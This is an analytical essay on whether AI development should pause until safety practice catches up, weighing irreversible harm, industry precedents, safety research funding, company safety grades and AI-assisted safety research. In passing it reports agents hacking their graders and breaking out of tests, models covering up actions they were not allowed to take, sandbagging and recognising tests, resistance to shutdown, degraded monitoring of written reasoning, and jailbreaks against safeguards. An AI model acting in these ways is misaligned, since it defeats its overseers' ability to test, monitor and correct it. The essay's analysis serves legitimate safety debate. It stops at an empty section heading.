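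Society can endure most of the harm that AI has done so far. Banks can correct unfair loan decisions, companies can restore deleted files from backups, and stock markets recovered from the 2010 crash within minutes. Such remedies can't help a person who has died, but other people can still find the cause and fix it.

Some harms are hard to reverse even if they don't threaten everyone's survival. A developer can't recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, and nobody can withdraw an engineered virus that is already spreading. A writer at AI Impacts argues that care would be worthwhile even if there were no risk of extinction, because the first advanced systems will shape the ones that follow, and different starting points may lead to very different futures. That is plausible, but it's a weaker reason to wait, since nobody can yet say which starting points are good.

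Irreversible harm matters because it rules out trial and error. Suppose each new version of a technology has a 10% chance of a serious failure. Over 20 versions, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If people can recover from a failure, they will probably investigate it and improve the design, but if they can't, they face an 88% chance of permanent disaster. Wiener made this point about machines that might one day control nuclear weapons, which could not learn from real wars because humanity would probably be gone before they had enough experience.

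Yudkowsky and Soares think the first AI strong enough to overpower humanity has to be safe on the first attempt. Developers can survive mistakes with weaker systems and learn from them, but a serious mistake with this one would be fatal. Developers will also have tested their methods only on weaker systems, which may behave differently.

Another argument for this view is that AI may pass the point quickly. Bensinger and colleagues note that Go programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. People may also be unable to intervene. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that a superintelligent system would take steps to prevent people from switching it off, since it could not achieve its objective while it was off. According to *Stop AI Now*, company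 leaders may intend to pause when a model becomes dangerous, but they will probably be unable to at the critical moment, because the AI may already have escaped or because no single person is really in control.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, expect change to be gradual. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish the invention of a new AI method from its adoption, when people start using products based on it. Adoption is slow where safety matters most. Hospitals, for example, do not start relying on a new model to treat patients the week it is released, so people have time to find and fix faults. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put more weight on making society resilient than on preventing every failure.

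This argument is persuasive about hospitals but less so about hacking. A criminal doesn't need a regulator's approval to use a new model, and an agent can break out of a test before anyone has adopted it. Hacking ability can also improve abruptly. In the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, one OpenAI model failed every time, and its successors succeeded in every completed run.

The Hugging Face incident is evidence for both sides. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. No one was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and the incident helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down, which is how gradualists expect warnings to work. But Amodei also fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

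A warning is useful only if it leaves people enough time to fix the problem. Russell gives the example of an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution, because nobody knows how long one would take. If Amodei's estimate is right and the repair takes two years, the warning came too late unless developers also slow down.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, expects these disagreements to last until it is too late to change course (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). He puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50% and wants a pause now. He does not claim the figure is precise, and bases it largely on how many fundamental debates remain open.

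Premise 2 is clearly true of some harms, including deaths and the release of dangerous models, but uncertain for the largest ones. The claim about a first critical attempt holds only if there is a fairly sharp point beyond which people can't recover, and if lessons from weaker systems don't carry over. Some evidence supports the second condition, since Anthropic found that safety training in chat had not prepared Claude to behave well when using tools. But tests revealed that failure, and Anthropic then reduced it. The evidence supports a serious possibility of irreversible disaster, which is enough to justify caution but doesn't show that every gradual approach will fail.

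### Aviation, medicines and nuclear power

People who want AI companies to slow down often point out that airlines and drug companies must show that their products are safe before selling them. In both industries, though, the rules mostly came after people had died.

The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, but the US government began certifying aircraft and licensing pilots only after a 1926 law. Engineers have still had to learn from accidents since then. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two broke up in the air in 1954. Investigators repeatedly pressurised a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and found that the metal was cracking from fatigue, which later designers took into account. The Boeing 737 MAX passed modern certification, but two crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

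Drug regulation followed a similar path. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, a 1962 law also required evidence that drugs worked. Companies now usually test a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then on a few people, and then on many more, continuing only if the earlier results are good enough.

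Drug trials are the best guide to advancing AI in steps, but a trial tests a drug for a stated use, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. Drug law also controls whom a company may give a drug to, while leaving chemists largely free to make new molecules in the laboratory. The law is therefore a precedent for checking AI before release, but a much weaker one for restricting what developers may train.

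Early nuclear research is a clear example of safety coming first. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, they had already built control rods to stop the reaction. They pulled the last rod out a little at a time and compared the measured radiation with Fermi's prediction at each stage. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists also calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom counts that test as the first human-made existential risk because people at the time could not be sure the atmosphere wouldn't ignite, although this turned out to be physically impossible.

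In both cases the physicists could use a theory to predict what would happen, so they could check the danger before facing it. AI developers have no theory as good. They can often predict how a model's average score will improve with more computing power, but not which dangerous abilities it will have.

That early care did not prevent the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Russell argues that these disasters deprived the world of much of the benefit of nuclear power. From 1991 to 2010, the industry added about a tenth as much new capacity per year as it had just before Chernobyl. On this account, safety work protects a technology's benefits as well as the public. But the slowdown had other causes, such as the rising cost of building reactors. Some of the electricity that reactors would have produced came instead from coal, whose smoke kills people every year, so advocates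 of delay also have to count the harm that continues while a useful technology is held back.

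## Whether safety lags behind capability

A premise of the safety-first argument is that safety practice has already fallen behind what AI can do. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, made that claim when the 2026 edition came out, saying that the gap between the pace of progress and people's ability to put effective safeguards in place "remains a critical challenge" (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

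Nobody can directly measure the gap between capability and safety, because the two have no common unit. Researchers can say that a model completes hacking tasks that would take an expert ten hours, or that it refuses 90% of harmful requests, but they can't subtract one number from the other. People who say that safety lags may mean that too few people work on it, that its methods are too weak for current models, that companies and governments respond too slowly, or that AI is causing more and more harm. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a small field might have excellent methods if its problems were easy.

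### Papers, staff and money

In 2024 Bengio and colleagues wrote in *Science* that an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory had put the share at about 2% for 2017 to 2022, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024).

Safety's share has since grown quickly, at least at the main academic conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. It counted 9 safety papers in 2019 (0.3% of that year's papers), 101 in 2023 (1.5%) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%). The 2026 figures leave out one of the three conferences, which was still to come.

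The 8.3% covers three conferences rather than all AI publications, and it leaves out topics such as fairness and factual accuracy, so it is not an update of the 1–3% estimate. It also misses the blog posts, reports and preprints in which much safety work appears. The field is much larger when all English-language safety articles are counted. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* data, 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 had an author at an American organisation. These made up 21% of the total, which was therefore about 56,000.

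Safety papers have multiplied faster than other AI papers, but more slowly than the computing power behind notable AI models. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of safety papers at the three conferences grew about sevenfold, while the number of other papers less than doubled. Computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, or nearly elevenfold over two years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

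The growth is also uneven. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and only nine are on control, which aims to prevent harm even if a model is misaligned.

Figures for staff and money are much weaker. A summary written by a language model in Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources* estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time researchers work on AI safety worldwide, 600 on technical problems and 500 on governance. It puts the field's funding at $150–400 million a year and says that capability work gets about 10,000 times as much. That ratio looks too high, because it implies spending of $1.5–4 trillion a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes companies as investing hundreds of billions in infrastructure. If capability work received $500 billion a year, it would still get roughly 1,250 to 3,300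 times as much as safety.

A low share does not by itself mean that safety gets too little. Training a frontier model takes vast amounts of hardware, while many safety studies need only a few researchers and access to a finished model. Companies can also copy one another's safety methods, so each method needs to be invented only once. Some research that counts as capability work, such as teaching models to follow instructions accurately, also makes them safer. Even *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which favours devoting a very high share of companies' research to safety, warns that the share of publications is only doubtfully connected to what really matters.

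A high share would not prove that safety gets enough attention, either. Ten thousand papers on interpretability would not help much if the most urgent problem were how to contain agents. The argument that safety lags behind capability therefore depends more on how well existing safety methods work than on the share.

### Tests that models can recognise

In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues described an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. They cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models' error rates rose by 10–30 percentage points, and the errors included endorsing conspiracy theories and giving dangerous medical advice. Yet these models scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones.

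Some of this gap exists because general-purpose AI has too many uses to test them all. But part of it grows as models become more capable. The report found that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use, and that they more often exploited loopholes in the tests. In some experiments, models also performed below their ability in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The same test may therefore be less informative about this year's model than it was about last year's.

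Bengio and colleagues also point out that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability targets. Computer scientists cannot yet give a comparable assurance that a model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. They have proved some safety properties mathematically, but the proofs assume that real conditions match the test conditions, and the methods do not yet work on large models.

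The report's findings on safeguards against misuse are more mixed. Attacks designed to get harmful answers from models had become less successful but still worked relatively often. One public project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers use such attacks to train models to resist them, and attackers then look for new ones.

Developers can improve protection by combining safeguards. If three independent filters each stopped 90% of harmful requests, only 0.1% would get through all three. But real filters are not independent, and a trick that gets past one may get past the others, so the true figure would probably be higher.

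### Looking inside the model

Researchers would depend less on tests if they understood how a model worked inside. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

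One reason is that a common way of monitoring models may be getting worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute had warned that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops, as its *Technical primer* (2026) recounts. In December, the institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

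Lindsey's other main reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their developers did not allow. Investigators want to know what was happening inside the model during these incidents, which may not be clear from its outputs.

The team has made progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change of direction, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

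These changes are only partly a setback. A monitor can be useful without a complete theory of the model, just as doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. But two leading teams now give less priority to full understanding while models keep becoming more capable. For some time, developers will probably have to decide whether to release models that nobody fully understands.

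### Grades for AI companies

Institutions can lag even when good methods exist. Bengio and colleagues note that major legislation typically takes years, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that members of the US Congress introduced the strongest federal AI bills so far only in December 2026.

Companies can act faster than legislatures, but many have not. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July on the American school scale, from A+ to F. The table shows their overall grades and their grades in two of the index's six areas. "Existential safety" concerns how well a company is preparing for the most extreme risks, such as losing control of AI.

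| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

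Seven experts reviewed public documents and the companies' survey answers, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They considered 37 indicators, such as whether a company had a policy to protect whistleblowers, and graded each company in each area against a fixed standard. The index averaged their assessments.

Of the eight companies that also had a grade in the previous edition, four fell, three stayed the same and only Meta improved. But small differences can change a grade. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, though it was only 0.02 points short of keeping its C+.

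The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the companies' voluntary safety system began to erode before governments had a durable alternative in place.

There are good reasons not to take the grades too literally. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how the panel reached its results. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely particular models perform in use. The grades also cover governance and transparency, and ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company that did careful safety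 work in secret would get a poor grade.

The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is also not neutral. It organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and in early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, which it lists in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. Some of the experts are campaigners too, including Sneha Revanur, who leads the advocacy group Encode. A panel with other views might have set a lower standard and awarded more Bs.

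The weakened pledges are stronger evidence of an institutional lag than the grades, because anyone can compare the old documents with the new ones. These companies promised to wait for safety in certain circumstances, then weakened that promise as their models became more powerful. This doesn't show that their everyday safety work has got worse.

### Whether harm is rising

An increase in the harm AI does would be the most direct sign that safety was falling behind, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe most of these harms are. Bengio and colleagues found that individual cases of AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail were well documented, but that data on how often they occur overall remained limited.

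Even reliable totals of AI harm would be hard to interpret, because people are using AI much more. If use doubled while harm per use fell by a third, total harm would still rise by a third. A rising total might be a good reason to regulate AI, but it wouldn't show that safety methods had stopped improving.

The kinds of harm are more informative than the number of cases. In 2026, agents broke out of tests run by experts and attacked outsiders' systems. The experts had strong reasons to contain the agents and failed, so at least some of their containment methods were inadequate for the models they were testing.

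### Stronger safeguards at some companies

Other evidence suggests that safety practice has kept up reasonably well against particular dangers. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost to an attacker of reliably getting four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300.

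FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, made up entirely of defences that some developers already use. This suggests that the weaker models fell short because their developers had not applied the better existing methods well enough. An attacker with more time and money might still get past the safeguards on the two stronger models.

Safety methods can also advance faster than their developers expect. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to build a system that could find ways round its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October, after comparing the system with bounties on its biological weapons filters, though Anthropic judged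 the result itself.

More companies have also published plans for managing severe risks. Twelve published or updated their plans in 2025, and by mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute found that five leading companies had produced fuller versions, but noted that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, so the number of plans is a poor measure of how much safer their models are.

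Newer models also behave better in some tests. Certain failures, such as making up facts, have become less common, and in OpenAI's simulation Astra never attacked the forbidden targets that GPT-5.6 Sol had often tried to reach. But the improvement is uneven. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that leading models differ widely in how they behave as autonomous agents, and that open-weight models do worst.

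Safety can improve and still fall further behind capability. Suppose testers can reliably assess an agent on tasks of up to one hour, while the best agents can do two-hour tasks. A year later, testers can assess three-hour tasks, but agents can do ten-hour ones. The length of task that testers can assess has tripled, yet the gap has grown from one hour to seven.

### Safety scores that mostly measure capability

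Some apparent safety progress may be capability progress. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models and found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capabilities. A developer could therefore train a more capable model and present its higher safety score as safety progress without having done any safety research, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a safety benchmark asks about common medical myths. A model that knows more medicine will probably do better, whether or not its developers worked on safety. Three models score 40, 60 and 80 on capability and 50, 60 and 70 on safety, so each extra point of capability goes with half a point of safety. For a new model with a capability score of 90, this trend predicts a safety score of 75. That would be a record, but not evidence of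 separate safety progress. A safety score of 85 would be ten points above the prediction, which might be the result of better safety work.

Higher scores on a safety benchmark can be a real benefit even if they correlate strongly with capability. Patients, for example, are better off if a model stops repeating medical myths. A high correlation also doesn't prove that capability caused the higher scores, because the companies with the best models may also spend the most on safety training. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because a test that measured nothing useful would also have one.

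The most convincing evidence of safety progress therefore comes from comparing models of similar capability. FAR.AI's results are useful evidence because all four models were leading ones, yet the cost of breaking them varied enormously. The OpenAI experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues is stronger evidence, because the model they rewarded for good traits outdid one trained with the same amount of computing power. The difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to interpret, because Astra is also the more capable model.

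Rising safety scores can also hide dangers that grow with capability. A model may score higher because it has become better at recognising tests. Developers need to check whether a model behaves the same when it sees no sign of a test, which becomes harder as models get better at noticing such signs.

### Where the lag is clearest

The evidence that safety lags behind capability is strongest for assurance, the methods used to check that a model is safe. Developers can't reliably predict from tests how a model will behave in use, and two of their main sources of evidence, tests and the model's written reasoning, may become less reliable as models improve. More money might help, but the problem would remain even if safety already received half of all AI spending.

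There is also a good case that institutions lag behind capability, especially at the weaker companies, which have not matched their competitors' defences. The figures on papers and funding show only that safety is a small part of AI research, not how large it should be. The data on harm are too poor to tell us much about whether safety lags.

Safety also lags further behind capability for some dangers than for others. The best companies have become much better at stopping people from misusing their models, but their ability to test and monitor autonomous agents looks much weaker. A single verdict on safety would hide this difference. A delay would be most useful where safety methods are weakest, provided that researchers could use the time to improve them.

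## Whether safety can advance while capability waits

The safety-first argument assumes that safety practice can catch up if capability development pauses. Many AI developers doubt this. They say people learn to make AI safe by building and using capable systems, so a pause would delay safety too and mostly postpone the danger.

The case against waiting rests on three claims: some faults appear only in stronger models, real use reveals harms that tests miss, and capable AI can do safety research itself. All three are at least partly true, but how much they count against waiting depends on the kind of safety work and the length of the wait.

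### Learning from release

OpenAI releases gradually stronger systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". Its *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump. Developers who expect a jump can only practice for it, which is why OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, a weak language model by later standards, for fear of malicious use. The company now regards the first AGI as one point in a long series of systems, and if progress is continuous in this way, the current system is a good guide to the next one.

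OpenAI's early experience supports the claim about real use. After giving outside developers access to its models for two years, beginning with GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. It also found weaknesses in the usual tests.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which the company allowed limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions and began monitoring whole sequences of actions as well as single ones. Then it restored limited access. OpenAI found that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, a link that has not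 been shown for most safety tests.

OpenAI takes this as support for iterative deployment. It is good evidence that developers learn things from using a model that they don't learn from testing it, but OpenAI learned them without releasing the model to the public. The company also had to stop using the model while it repaired the safeguards, which is roughly what the safety-first argument recommends. The two approaches are more similar than they sound, and differ mainly over who decides when to stop and how strong the evidence must be before work resumes.

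Gradual release also needs enough time between releases to turn one model's failures into safeguards for the next. If a company needs four months to do this but releases a new model every two months, the safeguards based on the first model will be ready only when the third comes out. Economists have modelled this kind of learning from use, but it cannot make gradual release safe if an early failure is irreversible.

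### Which safety work needs a frontier model

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes a broader case for doing safety research on the strongest models. Some serious problems may arise only when AI is near human level. Some safety methods also need a large model. In debate, for example, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, and researchers can't learn much about the method from models that argue badly. Researchers also need to see how their methods change as models grow. Finally, if large models are dangerous, people will want compelling evidence, which may have to come from large models.

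Emergent misalignment fits this argument well, because Betley and colleagues found hardly any of it in weaker models. Researchers who had only those models might have missed it.

However, once people knew about the effect, they could study it on smaller, cheaper models, as Vetter and colleagues did. Other useful results, such as the finding that a coin-game agent had learned the wrong goal, did not require a strong model.

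| Safety work | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules, training inspectors, planning for emergencies | No model | Legal protection for whistleblowers |
| Studying how training shapes goals | A small model | The coin game |
| Explaining a fault that people already know about | Often a small or older model | Features behind emergent misalignment |
| Finding out how current agents fail | A current frontier model | OpenAI's model for long tasks |
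| Finding faults that no current model has | A stronger model than anyone has built | Unknown |

A pause in training stronger models would rule out only the work in the last row. Researchers could still study the best existing models, which have many unfixed faults. The objection is therefore weak against a pause of a year or two, but it gets stronger as researchers run out of things to learn from old models. It was also stronger in 2023, when Amodei argues that models were too simple for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them.

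But a method that works on small models may fail on a large one, so researchers would need to recheck some results from a long pause when it ended.

### Dileep George and Steven Byrnes

A more basic form of the objection is that nobody can make AGI safe before seeing what it looks like. Dileep George, who works on AI and neuroscience at Google DeepMind, took roughly this view in a podcast interview. He expected AGI to develop gradually and thought people would notice problems along the way and adapt. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that researchers should first work out how to give an AGI good motives.

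Byrnes and George both thought that AGI would probably come from a learning method like that of the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, rather than from language models. Byrnes was also no keener than George on government regulation of large training runs. He was arguing about the order in which scientists should solve problems.

Byrnes separates the part of a mind that learns how the world works from the part that determines what it wants. In humans, he says, the cortex does the learning, while the drives that make people enjoy food or seek out friends come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem. George was trying to discover how the cortex works. Byrnes thinks success would bring AGI closer without showing anyone how to control its motives, and that good motives won't appear by themselves. For example, if programmers permanently set the reward of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing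 program, to zero, it would make random moves rather than become kind to its opponents.

He also gave reasons why gradual progress might not provide enough warning:

- Few people pay attention to a new method until it works extremely well, and by then dangerous AGI might be a couple of years away or less.
- Developers could immediately run the new method on the vast stock of chips they had bought for other kinds of AI.
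- An AI with bad aims might behave well until it was strong enough to get its way, so the danger could grow without any visible increase in problems.
- Controlling an AGI's motives might take many years of research, even with trial and error.

Byrnes is right that gradual progress can still be fast. But he concedes that nobody has a technical plan for setting an AGI's motives precisely, and that some possible approaches might never work. This partly supports George's view, because researchers with no system to test their ideas on can be wrong for a long time without finding out.

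Progress in language models has since weakened the assumption that George and Byrnes shared. If AGI develops from language models, people will not overlook it, and researchers can already study similar systems, which helps George's case. But the worry about an AI that behaves well until it is powerful now looks more serious, because models have become better at telling tests from real use.

### AI systems as safety researchers

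Capable AI might also help by doing the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track how much AI research is done by AI. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the figure was 1% in March. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research but did none of it fully autonomously.

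Some of that research concerns safety. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment, published in April 2026, that tested whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are.

The experiment measured how much of the gap between two scores the method closed. The lower score was the weak supervisor's own, and the higher was the strong model's after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, and the strong model reached 70% with only the weak model's supervision, the method would have closed half the gap.

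Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared their findings with one another.

This result is impressive, but the set-up helped the agents a lot. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents always had a measure of their progress. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, the models that most need supervision.

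Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. It collected 129 moments when a human researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed a model the work up to that point, and had another Claude model judge whose next step was better. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's step 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude could therefore help spot mistakes but could not yet replace a good researcher's judgement.

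### Whether AI labour helps safety as much as capability

AI labour will narrow the safety lag only if it speeds up safety work at least as much as capability work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* treats whether this will happen as an open question and says that existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not answer it.

The evidence about capability is better. The nonprofit METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credited AI with about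 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that AI accounts for less than half of that acceleration. The paper's model makes the speed of progress proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is research labour and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. Doubling labour alone makes progress 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, so some of the acceleration comes from that added computing power.

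Even the size of the effect on staff is disputed. Anthropic estimated that its employees' productivity gains would have to be roughly ten times larger to double the overall pace of progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that speeding up employees' work only about fivefold would be enough.

AI may speed up safety research less than capability research, because AI does best when it can measure its own success. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of speeding up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Nobody has an equally clear measure of whether a model has hidden aims.

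AI could speed up both safety and capability research and still leave safety further behind, if it speeds up capability research more. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI does some parts of a job ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If it can speed up 80% of capability research, that research takes 0.2 + 0.08, or 28%, of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. If it can speed up only half of safety research, that research takes 0.5 + 0.05, or 55%, of the original time, so it goes about 1.8 times faster.

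On the other hand, many safety experiments need little computing power, so extra labour might help them more than it helps capability research, which often has to wait for chips. Companies also choose what their AI works on. Anthropic estimated that safety received about 6% of its research computing power in a sample week in July 2026, with work that helped safety and capability equally counted as capability work. KSL carried a Reuters report that the safety share rose to 12% for research done by AI, which would mean that AI-driven research favoured safety slightly more than research overall did. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes the 12% as the share of all research computing power that AI-driven work used, in which case the figure doesn't show how much of that work went to safety.

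Either way, the company could double the share of its research computing power that goes to safety by moving another 6% there. AI labour can therefore be a reason to pause capability work at the right moment. Once AI can do good safety research, a developer that pauses can assign thousands of AI researchers to safety, which nobody could have done in 2023.

The plan's one serious weakness is that developers would use AI they don't fully trust to decide whether its successors are safe. Anthropic warns that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build new ones. People would have to check the research, and Anthropic has found that human review of AI-written code is a bottleneck. A tenfold increase in safety papers would be much less useful if researchers could check only twice as many as they can now.

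### If careful developers stop and careless ones continue

Even if a pause would help safety research, a single company might achieve little by pausing alone. Anthropic argues that this would mainly change which developer leads, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

This is a strong objection to some pauses by a single company, but it doesn't follow that a careful company should keep racing. Suppose a careful company has a 10% chance of causing a disaster with its first very powerful system, and a careless rival has a 30% chance. If the careful company stops, the risk is 30%. If both continue and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 37% (1 − 0.9 × 0.7), so the careful company has increased the danger by continuing.

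Staying ahead reduces the total risk only if it changes what the rival does or how much damage the rival can do. The careful company might share its safety methods, use its own AI to fix other people's software, or persuade governments to act. In this example, it would have to reduce the rival's risk from 30% to below about 22% to justify continuing. That may be possible, but a company that cites competition as its reason for racing should be able to say how it will use its lead.

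Every company can also describe its rivals as careless. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. Anthropic may sincerely want companies to slow down together, but outsiders can't distinguish that from a convenient excuse.

The more promising reply is that developers could wait together. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It also says verification is difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing shared measures of capability for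 this purpose in late 2026. The competition objection is therefore much weaker against a verifiable agreement than against one company's decision to wait.

### Hardware that piles up during a pause

Another worry is that a pause would make later progress more abrupt, because factories would keep making AI chips while developers waited. If computing power for AI kept growing at its recent rate through a two-year pause, developers would have almost eleven times as much by the end. They could then jump to a far larger model without having studied any of the sizes in between, and so lose the main advantage of gradual release.

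Tadepalli's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect on research. If computing power for experiments grew elevenfold and labour stayed the same, research after the pause would progress about 2.9 times as fast as before (11^0.45). The formula describes ordinary growth and may not hold for so large a jump, but the worry is reasonable.

The amount of hardware that would build up during a pause depends on what the pause covers. If companies could not train larger models, they would have less reason to buy chips, but they would still need many to run existing models for their customers. Those chips could later be used to train new models. A pause that also limited computing power for research would lead to a smaller buildup, and Tadepalli argues that the Anthropic data support such rules.

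Developers could use hardware stored during a pause to make a sudden jump in capability, but whoever enforced the pause could require them to resume in steps, for example by training a model three times larger than the last and checking it before going further. This would work only if the rules stayed in force after the pause ended, when companies would be most impatient to catch up. A pause with a fixed end date and no plan for what follows is therefore much riskier than one that ends gradually.

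If Byrnes is right, avoiding a pause would not remove the problem, because hardware can also pile up before someone discovers a much better way to train AI. Developers could then apply the new method at once to all the chips they already have.

### Slow adoption and resilience

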